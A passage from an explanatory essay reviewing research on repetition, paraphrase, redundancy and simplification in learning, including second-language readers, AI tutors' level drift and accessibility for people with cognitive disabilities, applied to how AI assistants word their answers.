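Repeating an idea in new wording might help people more than repeating it verbatim, but variety doesn't always improve learning. New wording might hold people's attention better if they pay less attention to something they have just read, and it could give them another way to recall the idea. MacLeod and colleagues, who thought that mixing text and video might improve learning, gave 385 students the same lecture twice, as text both times, as video both times, or once in each form. Students who read the text twice did best on a multiple-choice test immediately afterwards, and those who had one of each did no better than those who watched the video twice. Since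 the text was a lightly edited transcript, mixing the forms changed the medium more than the wording, and a true paraphrase might do better.

The case for changing the example is stronger when the aim is understanding. In *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, Hausman and Rhodes (2018) asked students questions before they read a text, as a kind of preview. Students were more likely to repeat a wrong answer on the final test if the question was conceptual than if it was factual. Showing them the correct answers improved their scores on the same conceptual questions, but the researchers thought the students had probably memorised the answers without understanding the concepts. A tutor who explained photosynthesis using an oak tree could learn more about a student's understanding by asking about pondweed than by repeating the question about the oak.

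Previews may work better for simple associations. Karpicke describes experiments in which people guessed the second word of a pair, such as "tide" and "beach", before seeing it. They remembered the pair better, even though their guesses were nearly always wrong.

In *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, Butler and Roediger showed people three lectures on consecutive days and followed each with a different activity: studying a summary, taking a multiple-choice test or taking a short-answer test. A month later, people recalled more if they had studied a summary than if they had done nothing, but they recalled the most if they had taken the short-answer test.

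Writing a summary of a text may not help people remember it any better than rereading it does. In five experiments, Spirgel and Delaney (2014), in *Does Writing Summaries Improve Memory for Text?*, found no evidence that it did. People remembered the points they included in their summaries better than those they left out, but that could be because summarising a point helped them remember it, or because they chose the points they already knew best.

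### A question about photosynthesis

Suppose a student asks an assistant how photosynthesis works. The assistant explains that a plant takes in carbon dioxide and water, uses energy from light to turn them into sugar, and releases oxygen. She comes back a week later with another biology question, and her exam is five weeks after that.

The assistant could have ended its first answer with a summary: "Plants use light to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water." This would have shown her which points matter most. But if she had understood the explanation, she would have been rereading what she had just read, and immediate rereading is the kind of repetition that least helps people remember something a week later.

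A reworded explanation would be more useful to a learner who had misunderstood. She might think, as many people do, that a tree gets most of its material from the soil. Telling her that the carbon in the wood came from the air would address that mistake, while explaining again how plants make sugar and oxygen might not.

When she returns, the assistant could ask, "Before we start, where does a plant get the carbon in its sugar?" and confirm or correct her answer. The seven-day gap is close to ideal, since Cepeda and colleagues estimated that eight days is best for a test 35 days after the review. Their formula predicts recall of about 66% at the exam, compared with about 50% if the review had immediately followed the first session. The benefit they measured at this delay was larger than the formula predicts. But their participants were learning one-word answers to trivia questions, so the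 percentages for photosynthesis will probably differ.

If she can't answer, the assistant should explain it again. By then she has probably forgotten some of the original explanation, and she has just found out which part. There is much less reason to ask if her exam is in ten minutes or if she only wants help identifying a houseplant. The assistant also needs some record of the earlier conversation to know that there is something to ask about.

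### What trials of AI tutors add

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when students can get solutions from an assistant. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed to protect learning, and a control group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without help.

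| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with GPT Base did better while they had help and worse once they lost it. Similarly, students who reread can perform well during or just after study even though they have learned little. GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who had practised without AI.

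The trial didn't isolate the effect of repetition, because GPT Base could give students solutions they had never worked out, rather than restating something they had already learned. The two assistants also differed in more than their willingness to give answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that GPT Tutor's prompt included the solution to each problem, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself. Both used GPT-4. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its solutions.

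FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that produces learning. A student who asks to see a worked solution again may be doing this, or she may have tried the problem and got stuck on one step. A tutor could find out by asking her to show how far she got.

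## When does repeated material make learning worse?

A student who is stuck on one step of a solution may need a second explanation of it, but that explanation may cause other students to learn less, an effect known as the redundancy effect. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies of diagrams with captions and slide shows with narration, and the results are mixed.

### How a second version gets in the way

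In 1991, Chandler and Sweller gave students a lesson on how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body. A diagram showed the route, and a text described it. Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues (2021) explain in *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* that students could understand either one without the other. Students learned best from the diagram alone. When they had both, they learned more if the text was separate from the diagram than if the two were integrated.

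Suppose the diagram has an arrow from the right side of the heart to the lungs, and a sentence next to it says that blood flows from the right side of the heart to the lungs. A student who has followed the arrow already knows this, but she can't tell that the sentence adds nothing until she has read it, found the matching arrow, and kept both in mind while checking whether they agree. This leaves her less working memory for understanding why blood goes to the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body.

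This would also explain why separate text did less harm. Once a student understands the diagram, she can ignore a paragraph beside it, but it's hard to ignore words printed along the arrows.

Similarly, Torcasio and Sweller found that children who were beginning to read learned less when a story came with pictures that showed what the words said. Unrelated pictures did no harm, perhaps because the children ignored them. So repeating relevant material can distract more than adding something irrelevant. If the same is true of an AI assistant's answers, a closing summary that starts with "In short" should distract a reader less than restatements scattered through every paragraph, because she can recognize the summary and skip it.

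### Hearing and reading the same words

Redundancy does not always make learning worse. Adesope and Nesbit (2012), in *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments*, combined 57 studies of verbal redundancy, in which people hear and read the same words at the same time, as in a lecture with the speaker's words on screen. People who had both speech and text learned more than those who had only speech, and about as much as those who had only text.

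Adesope (2010), in *The Cognitive Effects of Verbal Redundancy and Animated Concept Maps on Learning*, estimated these differences in an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 48 comparisons and 3,192 participants. Speech with text beat speech alone by an average of 0.34 standard deviations but did worse than text alone by 0.13. The second difference was barely distinguishable from zero and disappeared in the published analysis.

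The individual results ranged from 1.09 standard deviations worse to 1.85 better. Pictures account for some of this variation. In lessons without pictures, Moreno and Mayer found that adding text to speech improved scores by between 0.79 and 1.43 standard deviations. In their lessons with pictures, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.85 to a gain of 0.68. People watching an animation of lightning have to look away from it to read a caption, but not to listen to an explanation.

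The amount of text on the screen also matters. Mayer, Heiser and Lonn added either the narrator's full sentences or short summaries of them to another lesson about lightning. Across the two versions, the added text lowered scores by 0.88 standard deviations. Mayer and Johnson later placed labels of two or three words beside the relevant part of the picture, which raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations. Adesope and Nesbit found that much of the advantage of speech with text over speech alone came from displaying key terms rather than every word.

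Adesope also found that adding a second channel helped when a lesson ran at a fixed speed but had no clear benefit when learners controlled the pace. He suggested that someone who mishears a word in a fixed-speed lesson can recover it from the text, while someone with a pause button can go back. The redundancy protects against errors, so it is less useful to people who can correct them another way.

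### Repeated content and competing channels

*Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (Trypke, Stebner and Wirth, 2023) reviewed 63 experiments and argued that researchers had been using "redundancy" for two problems. Content redundancy means that two sources give the same information, or that one of them gives information the learner doesn't need. Working memory channel redundancy means that two sources compete for the same mental channel. For example, a picture and a written caption compete because people need their eyes for both.

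Either can occur without the other. If an animation shows how to assemble a table and written text explains how tight to make the screws, the two compete for the eyes but don't repeat each other. A spoken description of a diagram repeats the diagram but leaves the eyes free. Trypke and colleagues sorted the experiments by what the designers had added to what:

| Addition | Competition between channels | Experiments | Typical result |
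|---|---|---|---|
| Narration added to pictures | None | 4 | Worse for people who knew the subject; better or no worse for beginners |
| Written text added to pictures | Both need the eyes | 11 | Mostly worse |
| Written text added to narration | Both are verbal | 7 | Better in five, worse in two |
| Written text added to narrated pictures | Both of the above | 44 | Mixed |

Some experiments appear in more than one row. The reviewers usually couldn't examine the lessons and had to judge from the researchers' descriptions whether the content overlapped, so they may have misclassified some of them.

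Albers, Trypke and colleagues (2023), in *Different types of redundancy and their effect on learning and cognitive load*, varied repeated content and competition between channels separately. Their 46 university students studied material with one, both or neither. Repeated content improved learning and reduced cognitive load, while competition impaired learning and increased the load. The material didn't depend on knowledge of any particular subject, so the students were in effect all beginners, who are most likely to benefit from repetition.

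A larger experiment gave a less tidy result. Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2024), in *The More, the Better?*, taught 158 people to solve logic puzzles in one of four formats:

| Format | Average learning score | Average difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Images and narration | 24.18 | 5.64 |
| Images and written text | 22.56 | 5.65 |
| Images, narration and written text | 23.79 | 6.33 |
| Narration and written text | 17.54 | 7.03 |

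Adding written text to narrated images changed the average score by less than half a point, although people rated the lesson as harder. The group with narration and text but no images did much worse. That could be because they got the words twice or because they had no images. The experiment had no group with narration alone or text alone, which would have helped show which explanation was right.

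The setting can also reverse the effect. In *Studying the effect of redundancy in a virtual reality classroom*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 104 fifth-grade students to study with or without redundant material, either in a laboratory or in a virtual classroom with programmed distractions. Students in the laboratory learned more without the redundant material, while those in the virtual classroom learned more with it.

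The researchers thought the distractions were the main reason. A child who looks away at the wrong moment gets another chance if the information appears twice. The two settings may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers measured learning only by how much the children retained. But most laboratory studies of redundancy remove distractions, so they may underestimate how much a repeat would help someone reading an answer on a crowded bus.

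### When an explanation becomes a repeat

Much of the variation depends on what people already know. Suppose a beginner and an expert read the same annotated solution:

5(*x* − 3) = 20

*x* − 3 = 4 (Divide both sides by 5, to undo the multiplication outside the brackets.)

*x* = 7 (Add 3 to both sides, to undo the subtraction.)

The beginner can't see where the 4 came from. Without the notes, she would have to try one operation after another while keeping both lines in mind. From the first note, she learns which operation to look for and why it works, so she can use her working memory to follow the method.

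The note explains the division to a beginner, but the expert recognises the step at a glance. If she reads the note, she has to match it to a step she already understands, and she learns nothing new from it. If she had planned to multiply out the brackets first, she also has to put her own method aside to follow the one shown.

Support that helps beginners can lose its value or do harm as their knowledge grows, a pattern researchers call expertise reversal. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller found that trainees who were new to a technical diagram learned more when it came with narration. After the same trainees had further training, that advantage disappeared and the diagram alone worked better.

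Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* ties the effect to knowledge of the particular subject, so an experienced chemist can be a beginner in tax law. It can also take very little knowledge to count as an "expert". *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment in which 93 students learned to analyse data with a computer program. The "experts" were students whose introductory text had included extra examples and illustrations. The effect of adding explanations to the program depended on which introduction students had read, but only when they had to apply what they had learned to new problems, not when they just had to remember it.

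If a better introduction can make that much difference, a user could go from beginner to expert during one conversation. An explanation she needed in the assistant's second message might be redundant by the sixth.

The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. It found effects in both directions that are large enough to matter. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with less.

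Suppose that half of an assistant's users are beginners and half are experts, and that these figures apply to them. Compared with giving everyone little support, giving everyone a lot would improve the average result by only

(0.505 − 0.428) / 2 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations.

Giving extra support only to the beginners would improve it by 0.505 / 2, or about 0.25. An assistant that misjudged one user in five would still improve it by about 0.16. Adapting to the reader therefore helps several times as much as any uniform policy, as long as the assistant can judge people's knowledge reasonably well.

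The gain from adapting repetition might be smaller, because "support" covers many kinds of guidance and repetition is at most a part of it. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. Knowledge is also a matter of degree, and these averages don't show how much someone must know before a particular explanation stops being useful.

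Reading ability may matter in the same way as subject knowledge. In *Assessing the Verbal Redundancy Effect by Adding Narration to Written Text* (2025), Arima, Baker and colleagues asked 77 American undergraduates, all native English speakers, to read short passages with or without a computer voice reading them aloud. On easy passages, narration improved comprehension for students with smaller vocabularies and reduced it for those with larger ones. It made no clear difference on harder passages, or on questions that tested only memory for the wording.

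The stronger readers may have done worse because of the pace as much as the repetition. With narration, the passage went by at 200 words a minute and the questions appeared as soon as the voice stopped, whereas without it students moved on when they were ready. Each student also answered only about four comprehension questions in each condition, so the pattern needs replicating.

### What learners prefer

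Repeating an idea in slightly different words may harm learning less than repeating it word for word. In *Reducing Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning*, Yue, Bjork and Bjork (2013) showed students a narrated animation of about four minutes on the life cycle of a star, with different captions for different groups. Immediately afterwards, the students wrote down what they remembered and answered transfer questions, which required combining facts from different parts of the lesson.

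The wording of the captions varied in small ways. Where the narrator said that stars "are born out of nebulae", the shortened caption read "begin in nebulae", and a full-length caption with slight changes read "are created from nebulae". A heavily reworded caption rearranged the whole sentence, putting the clouds of dust and gas first and stars last.

| Captions | Recall, first experiment | Transfer, first experiment | Recall, second experiment | Transfer, second experiment |
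|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 34% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Identical to the narration | 25% | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Shortened and slightly reworded | 39% | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| Full length, slightly reworded | Not tested | Not tested | 40% | 49% |
| Full length, heavily reworded | Not tested | Not tested | 28% | 30% |
| Shortened, with narration cut to match | Not tested | Not tested | 37% | 31% |

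The first experiment had 105 students and the second had 137. The evidence that identical captions did harm is weak. Students who saw them recalled less than students who saw no captions, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance, and their transfer scores were no lower. The evidence for shortened, slightly reworded captions is stronger, because in both experiments students who saw them recalled clearly more than students who saw identical captions.

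Yue and colleagues think that small differences in wording made students compare the meanings of the two versions, and so think about the content. If they're right, comparing versions can help people learn when they have time to finish. The heavily reworded captions probably took too long to compare before the animation moved on.

The shortened captions might also have helped by drawing attention to the main points, as Mayer and Johnson's labels did. The full-length, slightly reworded captions are a better test of wording alone, but their advantage over identical captions was less certain. The students took the tests straight after the lesson, so the experiments didn't show whether any benefits lasted.

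The students' preferences didn't match their results. In the first experiment, 34 of the 53 students who saw captions said they would prefer captions identical to the narration, and 13 preferred a summary. Most also thought identical captions would be best for learning. In the second experiment, about half of the students preferred identical captions, about a quarter preferred a summary, and five wanted full-length captions in different words.

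Each student had seen only one version, so these weren't direct comparisons. But identical captions are easy to follow, and students may have mistaken that ease for learning, much as students who reread a passage overestimate how well they will remember it. If users rate explanations by how smoothly they read, a reward model trained on those ratings could give higher scores to a version that teaches them less.

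### From narrated lessons to a text chat

Most of these lessons ran at a fixed speed, and many combined words with moving pictures. Someone using a text chat sets her own pace and can skip a sentence she recognises as a repeat. *Multimedia Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies, found that good design mattered more in fixed-pace lessons, such as lectures, than in self-paced ones, such as websites, and more for complex material. An unnecessary restatement in a chat therefore probably does less damage than an unnecessary caption in a lecture, though it could still hinder a reader who is struggling with difficult material.

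The findings about speech and text apply directly only when an assistant talks. Someone listening to an explanation of photosynthesis will probably learn more if the key terms also appear on her screen. If she is reading the explanation, hearing her phone read it aloud probably won't help her learn more, unless she finds the text hard to read. The results for pictures apply when an assistant draws a diagram and then describes it. If the diagram is clear on its own, the description could hinder learning, especially if the assistant prints it across the picture.

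Expertise reversal is the finding most likely to apply to AI assistants, because it depends on what people already know and researchers have found it with several kinds of teaching material. But an assistant can't use it to work out how many restatements a particular beginner needs.

The benefit of slight rewording is much less certain in a chat. Yue and colleagues' students heard one version while they read the other, but a chat user reads the restatement after the original. She may compare the two and understand the idea better, or she may skim the restatement because it looks familiar, as people sometimes do when they reread a text. None of these experiments tested a written explanation followed by a written restatement, which is the kind of repetition that chat assistants produce most easily.

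## Do people reading in a second language benefit from restatement?

Studies of second-language readers are closer to a text chat than studies of narrated lessons are. In several, researchers added paraphrases and definitions to written passages and tested learners' comprehension. The additions help some learners, but there is little evidence that they work better than simple wording.

### Easier words or extra explanation

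Writers mostly make a text easier for learners in one of two ways. Simplification removes difficult language, usually by using common words and short sentences. Elaboration keeps the difficult language and adds paraphrases, definitions and explicit links between ideas.

Suppose the woman with the antibiotic is still learning English, and she asks an assistant to explain a sentence from the leaflet in the box:

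| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Because the capsules can irritate the oesophagus, patients should remain upright for half an hour after each dose. | 18 |
| Simplified | The capsules can hurt your throat. Do not lie down for 30 minutes after you take one. | 17 |
| Elaborated | Because the capsules can irritate the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach, patients should remain upright, sitting or standing, for half an hour after each dose. | 29 |

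The simplified version is the easiest to read, but it drops "irritate", "oesophagus", "upright" and "dose", so it won't help her with those words when she sees them on the box. She also has to work out that the first sentence is the reason for the second, and "throat" is less accurate than "oesophagus". The elaborated version keeps all four words and explains two of them, but she has to read 15 words before she reaches the instruction, up from 7 in the original.

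Elaboration doesn't always lengthen a text this much. Ross, Long and Yano's *Simplification or Elaboration?* (1991) gives an example about Paco, a student who falls asleep in class because he works at night. The original has 17 words, the simplified version 19 and the elaborated version 26.

### Which version learners understand better

Ross and colleagues, who published their results in a journal in 1994, gave 13 English passages to 483 college students in Japan. Each student read all the passages in one of the three versions and answered the same 30 multiple-choice questions. The scores here are adjusted for small differences in how well the groups knew English grammar:

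| Version | Total words | Words per sentence | Estimated US school grade | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,563 | 23.7 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Simplified | 1,614 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Elaborated | 2,458 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 18.9 |

Students who read the simplified passages got about one more question right than those who read the originals, a small but probably real difference. Students who read the elaborated passages scored about halfway between the other two groups, and their scores weren't reliably different from either group's.

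Ross and colleagues found this impressive because the elaborated passages were much longer and had harder sentences, yet everybody had the same 70 minutes. That's a fair point, but the results are also consistent with elaboration having no effect. Given how much the scores varied, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of a third of a question to a gain of 1.4 questions.

The effect also seemed to depend on the type of question. Both modified versions helped students find facts stated in the passage. On questions that required an inference, the elaborated group did best, averaging 0.66 correct answers out of 2, compared with 0.51 for the simplified group and 0.48 for the original. Ross and colleagues suggest that the added detail gave students a second look at the key ideas. This would be a good reason to elaborate, but the evidence for it comes from only two questions.

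Oh (2001), in *Two Types of Input Modification and EFL Reading Comprehension*, also compared elaboration with simplification, testing 180 Korean high school students at two levels of English. The students read six passages and answered 18 questions about general meaning, details and inferences. Oh concluded that elaboration improved comprehension at least as much as simplification, and recommended it because it keeps more of the language that native speakers use.

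Advanced learners may not need restatement or simplification. Parker and Chaudron's *The Effects of Linguistic Simplification and Elaborative Modifications on L2 Comprehension* discusses three earlier studies in which the most advanced learners did equally well on every version, presumably because they could already read the original. In one pair of studies, paraphrases and synonyms helped only the weakest learners, and the very weakest did best with simplified text. This resembles expertise reversal, except that the extra help stopped being useful rather than becoming harmful.

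Simplification also saves second-language readers more time than it saves native speakers. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) covers experiments in which people read some news paragraphs in their original form and others simplified. Simplification clearly increased reading speed for 69% of the second-language readers and 42% of the native speakers. On average, it saved second-language readers 32 milliseconds a word and native speakers 12, or about 16 and 6 seconds over a 500-word answer.

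### One name for one thing

A writer who repeats a point also has to decide whether to repeat its key word. Chaudron (1983), in *Simplification of Input*, compared five ways for a lecturer to return to a topic. In a lecture about coffee, they might sound like this:

| Way of returning to the topic | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple noun | "Coffee grows well in shade." |
| Repeated noun | "Coffee. Coffee grows well in shade." |
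| Synonym | "This crop grows well in shade." |
| Rhetorical question | "What about coffee? It grows well in shade." |
| Conditional clause | "If we look at coffee, it grows well in shade." |

Second-language learners recognised the topic better after a repeated noun than after a simple noun, and recalled it better after a repeated noun than after a synonym or a conditional clause. Learners with relatively little English tended to have more trouble recalling topics from the grammatically complex forms. They may find a restatement that needs an extra clause harder to use than a repeated word.

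A synonym can also make a learner think the speaker has moved on to something else. In *Vocabulary elaboration in teachers' speech to L2 learners*, Chaudron (1982) analysed transcripts of school lessons for students learning English. He thought teachers sometimes explained words in so many ways that students couldn't tell whether they were hearing the same information again or something new.

An assistant could cause this confusion by varying its words for style. Suppose it tells the woman to take one capsule in the morning, to avoid milk for two hours after the tablet, and to finish the medication even if she feels better. A native speaker will probably realise that all three words refer to the antibiotic. A learner who looks up "capsule" and "tablet" will find that they are different things, and may wonder whether the pharmacist forgot to give her one of them.

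Using "capsule" throughout would avoid the problem without repeating information. "Swallow the capsule with water" and "Keep the other capsules in the box" share a word, but each tells the reader something new. A rule against repeating information therefore shouldn't discourage an assistant from reusing a term. The repetition penalty that Poddar and colleagues switched on could discourage such reuse, even when the term is the name of a medicine.

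Sometimes a learner needs to know two names, such as when the assistant says "antibiotic" and the label says "doxycycline". The assistant can explain once that doxycycline is the name of the learner's antibiotic and use only one of the names after that.

### Hearing the same words again

Verbatim repetition has a clearer use in speech, where a learner may miss a word the first time. Ross and colleagues list an experiment by Cervantes in which 16 university students wrote down a spoken passage better when they heard it repeated. In a similar task, Kelch found that slower speech helped. According to Parker and Chaudron, adding paraphrases and synonyms didn't help unless the speaker also slowed down, and then only when the researchers accepted different words with the right meaning. A paraphrase at full speed may give a struggling listener more unfamiliar sounds to work out.

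Captions repeat speech in writing. Native speakers generally learn about as much from text alone as from text with speech, but language learners may benefit more from having both, because they can fail to recognise a spoken word that they know in print. In *Modality of input and factors affecting incidental vocabulary learning* (2025), learners picked up the meanings of new words best from captioned video, followed by reading and then listening. The video also had pictures, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much the captions contributed.

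Watching the same video again seems to help less. *Incidental vocabulary learning from captioned video genres* (2025) tested whether learners recognised the form of new words and whether they knew the meanings, both immediately and later. Repeated viewing reliably improved only immediate recognition of the form. A learner who watches twice may therefore find a word familiar without knowing what it means.

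### Understanding the answer or learning the language

Whether to simplify or elaborate depends partly on what the reader wants. The woman with the antibiotic mainly needs to take it safely tonight, so a simplified answer may be enough. But if she is practising her English, removing every unfamiliar word leaves her no new words to learn.

People learn words from material they read or hear for its meaning. Webb, Uchihara and Yanagisawa (2023) combined 24 studies with 2,771 participants and found large gains on both the first test and follow-up tests. For spoken material, *A meta‐analysis and meta‐regression of incidental second language word learning* (De Vos, Schriefers and colleagues, 2018) reports an average gain of 1.05 standard deviations.

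Meeting a word more often helps people learn it, but only moderately. *The Effects of Repetition on Incidental Vocabulary Learning* (Uchihara, Webb and Yanagisawa, 2019) combined 45 results from 26 studies and found an average correlation of 0.34 between the number of encounters and learning. The number of encounters therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in learning (0.34 squared). The correlation varied with the learners' age, vocabulary and engagement, and with whether the encounters were spaced out.

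These correlations don't support restating whole sentences, because a learner can meet a word ten times without reading the same information twice. An assistant that explains "upright" once and then uses it in later answers gives her several encounters with the word while adding almost no length. Switching to "vertical" or "not lying down" each time would give her fewer encounters with it.

### How well AI models adapt to learners

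Studies of AI simplification have produced conflicting results. In *Does AI Simplification of Authentic Blog Texts Improve Reading Comprehension*, 105 Turkish undergraduates read original texts and versions simplified by ChatGPT, and they scored higher on comprehension and inference with the simplified versions. Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, compared an original passage with a version simplified by experts and one simplified by AI. Second-language readers understood neither simplified version better than the original, in an analysis that also considered their familiarity with the topic.

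Even when simplification works, the benefit can be modest. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a Google experiment with 4,563 people, found that AI simplification raised the share of correct answers by 3.9 percentage points. These were general readers, but Ross and colleagues' students improved by almost the same amount, 3.8 points, with human simplification. None of the three AI studies tested elaboration.

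A conversation is harder than a single text, because the model has to keep to the learner's level in every reply. Many researchers describe that level with the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) instructed four small models to tutor in Spanish at A1, B1 or C1 and simulated 360 nine-turn conversations. In each conversation, the same model played both tutor and student.

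The tutors used easier language for beginners than for advanced students, but their messages generally became longer and harder to read as conversations continued, and the differences between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift. The simulated students may have contributed to it, because they had no instructions to write like beginners. A real beginner's short, simple messages might have kept the tutor's language simpler.

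In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) tested real learners and still found drift. Six university students of Japanese, mostly beginners, each had four six-turn conversations with a chatbot that spoke its replies and displayed them on screen. After each reply, the students marked the words they didn't know and said whether they understood the overall meaning.

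| How the researchers controlled difficulty | Replies understood | Words or word parts not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Detailed instruction with examples | 58.3% | 11.0% |
| Choosing the easiest of five drafts | 58.3% | 12.1% |
| Steering each word | 83.3% | 8.0% |

In the last method, a small classifier predicts how difficult the sentence will be if the model continues with a particular token. The system combines this with the model's own preference:

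combined score = 0.8 × classifier's score + 0.2 × model's score.

Steering can make the model use an easier word where it would normally use a difficult one. With written instructions alone, the replies gradually became harder, but steering kept them about equally difficult throughout. Six students are too few for precise percentages, but the gap between 39% and 83% is large.

Developers can also reduce drift by repeating instructions to the model. In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions throughout the conversation history, each naming the difficulty level of the message that followed, so the model could use earlier messages as examples of each level. The average squared error was 1.62 when the instruction appeared only at the end and 0.82 with this method, so a typical miss fell from about 1.3 CEFR levels to 0.9. Adding four example conversations reduced the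 typical miss to about 0.7 levels.

A plain reminder can work too. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model began to exceed its word limit on the second turn, then kept to it again when the researchers restated the original rules on the fourth. GPT-4.1, a larger model, followed the rules throughout. These models are now old, and current ones may drift less.

Checking the level of each sentence can also discourage elaboration. The chatbot in *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) scores a draft by the share of its sentences at or below the learner's level, with half credit for sentences one level above. If seven sentences out of ten are easy enough, two are one level too hard and one is harder still, the draft scores (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. The system suggests ways to simplify drafts that are too difficult.

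The check would probably rate the elaborated sentence about the antibiotic as too hard for a beginner, because it is long and contains "oesophagus". It doesn't account for the explanation of the word, even if that explanation lets her understand it. A standard readability formula likewise rated Ross and colleagues' elaborated passages as harder than the originals, even though students who read the elaborated versions scored no worse.

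## When does restatement make an answer more accessible?

Disabled readers can need opposite things from the same answer. Someone who has forgotten the start of an explanation by the end may want the main point repeated, but someone using a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, has to listen to that point twice.

### Cognitive and learning disabilities

*Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) is design advice from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Developers can meet W3C's main accessibility standard without following any of this advice, so a compliant chatbot may still be hard to use for someone with a poor memory.

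According to W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Objective* on memory, a person with impaired working memory may hold only one to four pieces of information at once, compared with an average of seven. These figures are rough, since the more recent estimate of the average is about four. But someone who can hold only two items will lose track of instructions that most people find easy.

W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* on the same subject recommends that each step of a task contain all the information the user needs to carry it out. Suppose a man with a brain injury is taking the same antibiotic as the woman in the earlier examples. An assistant could tell him, "Take one capsule at 8 in the morning and one at 8 at night, and sit or stand for 30 minutes after each." To use this at night, he has to find the end of the sentence and connect it to the second capsule. Following W3C's advice,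 the assistant could write:

- Take 1 capsule at 8 in the morning. Sit or stand for 30 minutes.
- Take 1 capsule at 8 at night. Sit or stand for 30 minutes.

This repeats an instruction word for word, at the moment he needs it, and is only four words longer.

W3C's advice gives less support to the closing summaries that assistants usually write. Its pattern on long documents recommends a few plain sentences or bullet points that help people decide whether the content is relevant to them. A summary can only do that if it comes first. Headings can serve the same purpose in text under 300 words, so many chat answers don't need a summary.

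Reminders can also do harm. In its pattern on reminders, W3C tells websites to set them only when the user asks, because unwanted ones can fill a calendar until its owner can't use it. In *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022), a draft about chatbots and voice assistants, W3C suggests that a system could periodically remind users that it is waiting for a reply, but that this should be optional because some people would find it distracting or worrying. An assistant could be similarly cautious by offering once to remind the man about his evening capsule and accepting his answer.

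Guidance for easy read, a format with simple words, pictures and a clear layout, favours repetition more openly. Inclusion Europe's *Information for all*, standards written by people from eight countries, approves of repeating important information and explaining difficult words more than once. It also asks writers to use the same word for the same thing throughout, as Chaudron's work with language learners would suggest. One example begins two consecutive sentences with the name "Peter Smith", where many writers would use "he" the second time. Blum, Dax and Ebner, in guidance developed at the University of Graz, go further and advise always repeating a person's name instead of using a pronoun.

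But Inclusion Europe also tells writers to leave out anything readers don't need, and the European Union's *Easy to read guidelines* combine the same two rules. An easy-read writer makes room for repetition by cutting other material. Adding a summary to a 600-word answer would add repetition without cutting anything.

Viewers' complaints fit both rules. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, cites 2005 BBC research on people with learning disabilities who watched television news. Nearly half said it used too many unfamiliar words, and a third said it moved too fast. Others complained of too much information, or of jumps between stories without enough context. A sentence of background would help viewers follow the jumps, even if they had heard it the night before.

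There is little evidence that easy read improves understanding. *Easy Read Health Information for people with Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies. People valued the materials and wanted help with them, but evidence that the materials worked was limited, and most of the research was low quality. Buell (2017) had pointed out the same gap. Easy read changes the vocabulary, layout and pictures as well as the amount of repetition, so even a successful trial of the whole format wouldn't show whether the repetition helped.

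Wilson and colleagues also found that writers applied the guidance inconsistently. Disability Equality Scotland's *Our Easy Read Standards Project* reports that a working group in the UK has written shared standards and planned to review them in 2026 after testing. AI makes it much cheaper to produce such texts, but Šveřepa and El Amrani warn in *We want to understand the world we live in* that the plain-language documents some organisations create with it don't always make sense. In its standards, Inclusion Europe asks writers to have people with intellectual disabilities check a text, which an assistant can't do when answering a question on the spot.

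### Dementia

The evidence on repetition is more direct for people with dementia. Carers of people with Alzheimer's disease are often told to use simple sentences, speak slowly, and repeat things in the same words. *Sentence Comprehension in Alzheimer's Disease* (Small, Kemper and Lyons, 1997) tested all three recommendations with 15 patients who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's and 20 healthy older people. The study varied the complexity and speed of each sentence, and whether it was repeated verbatim or paraphrased.

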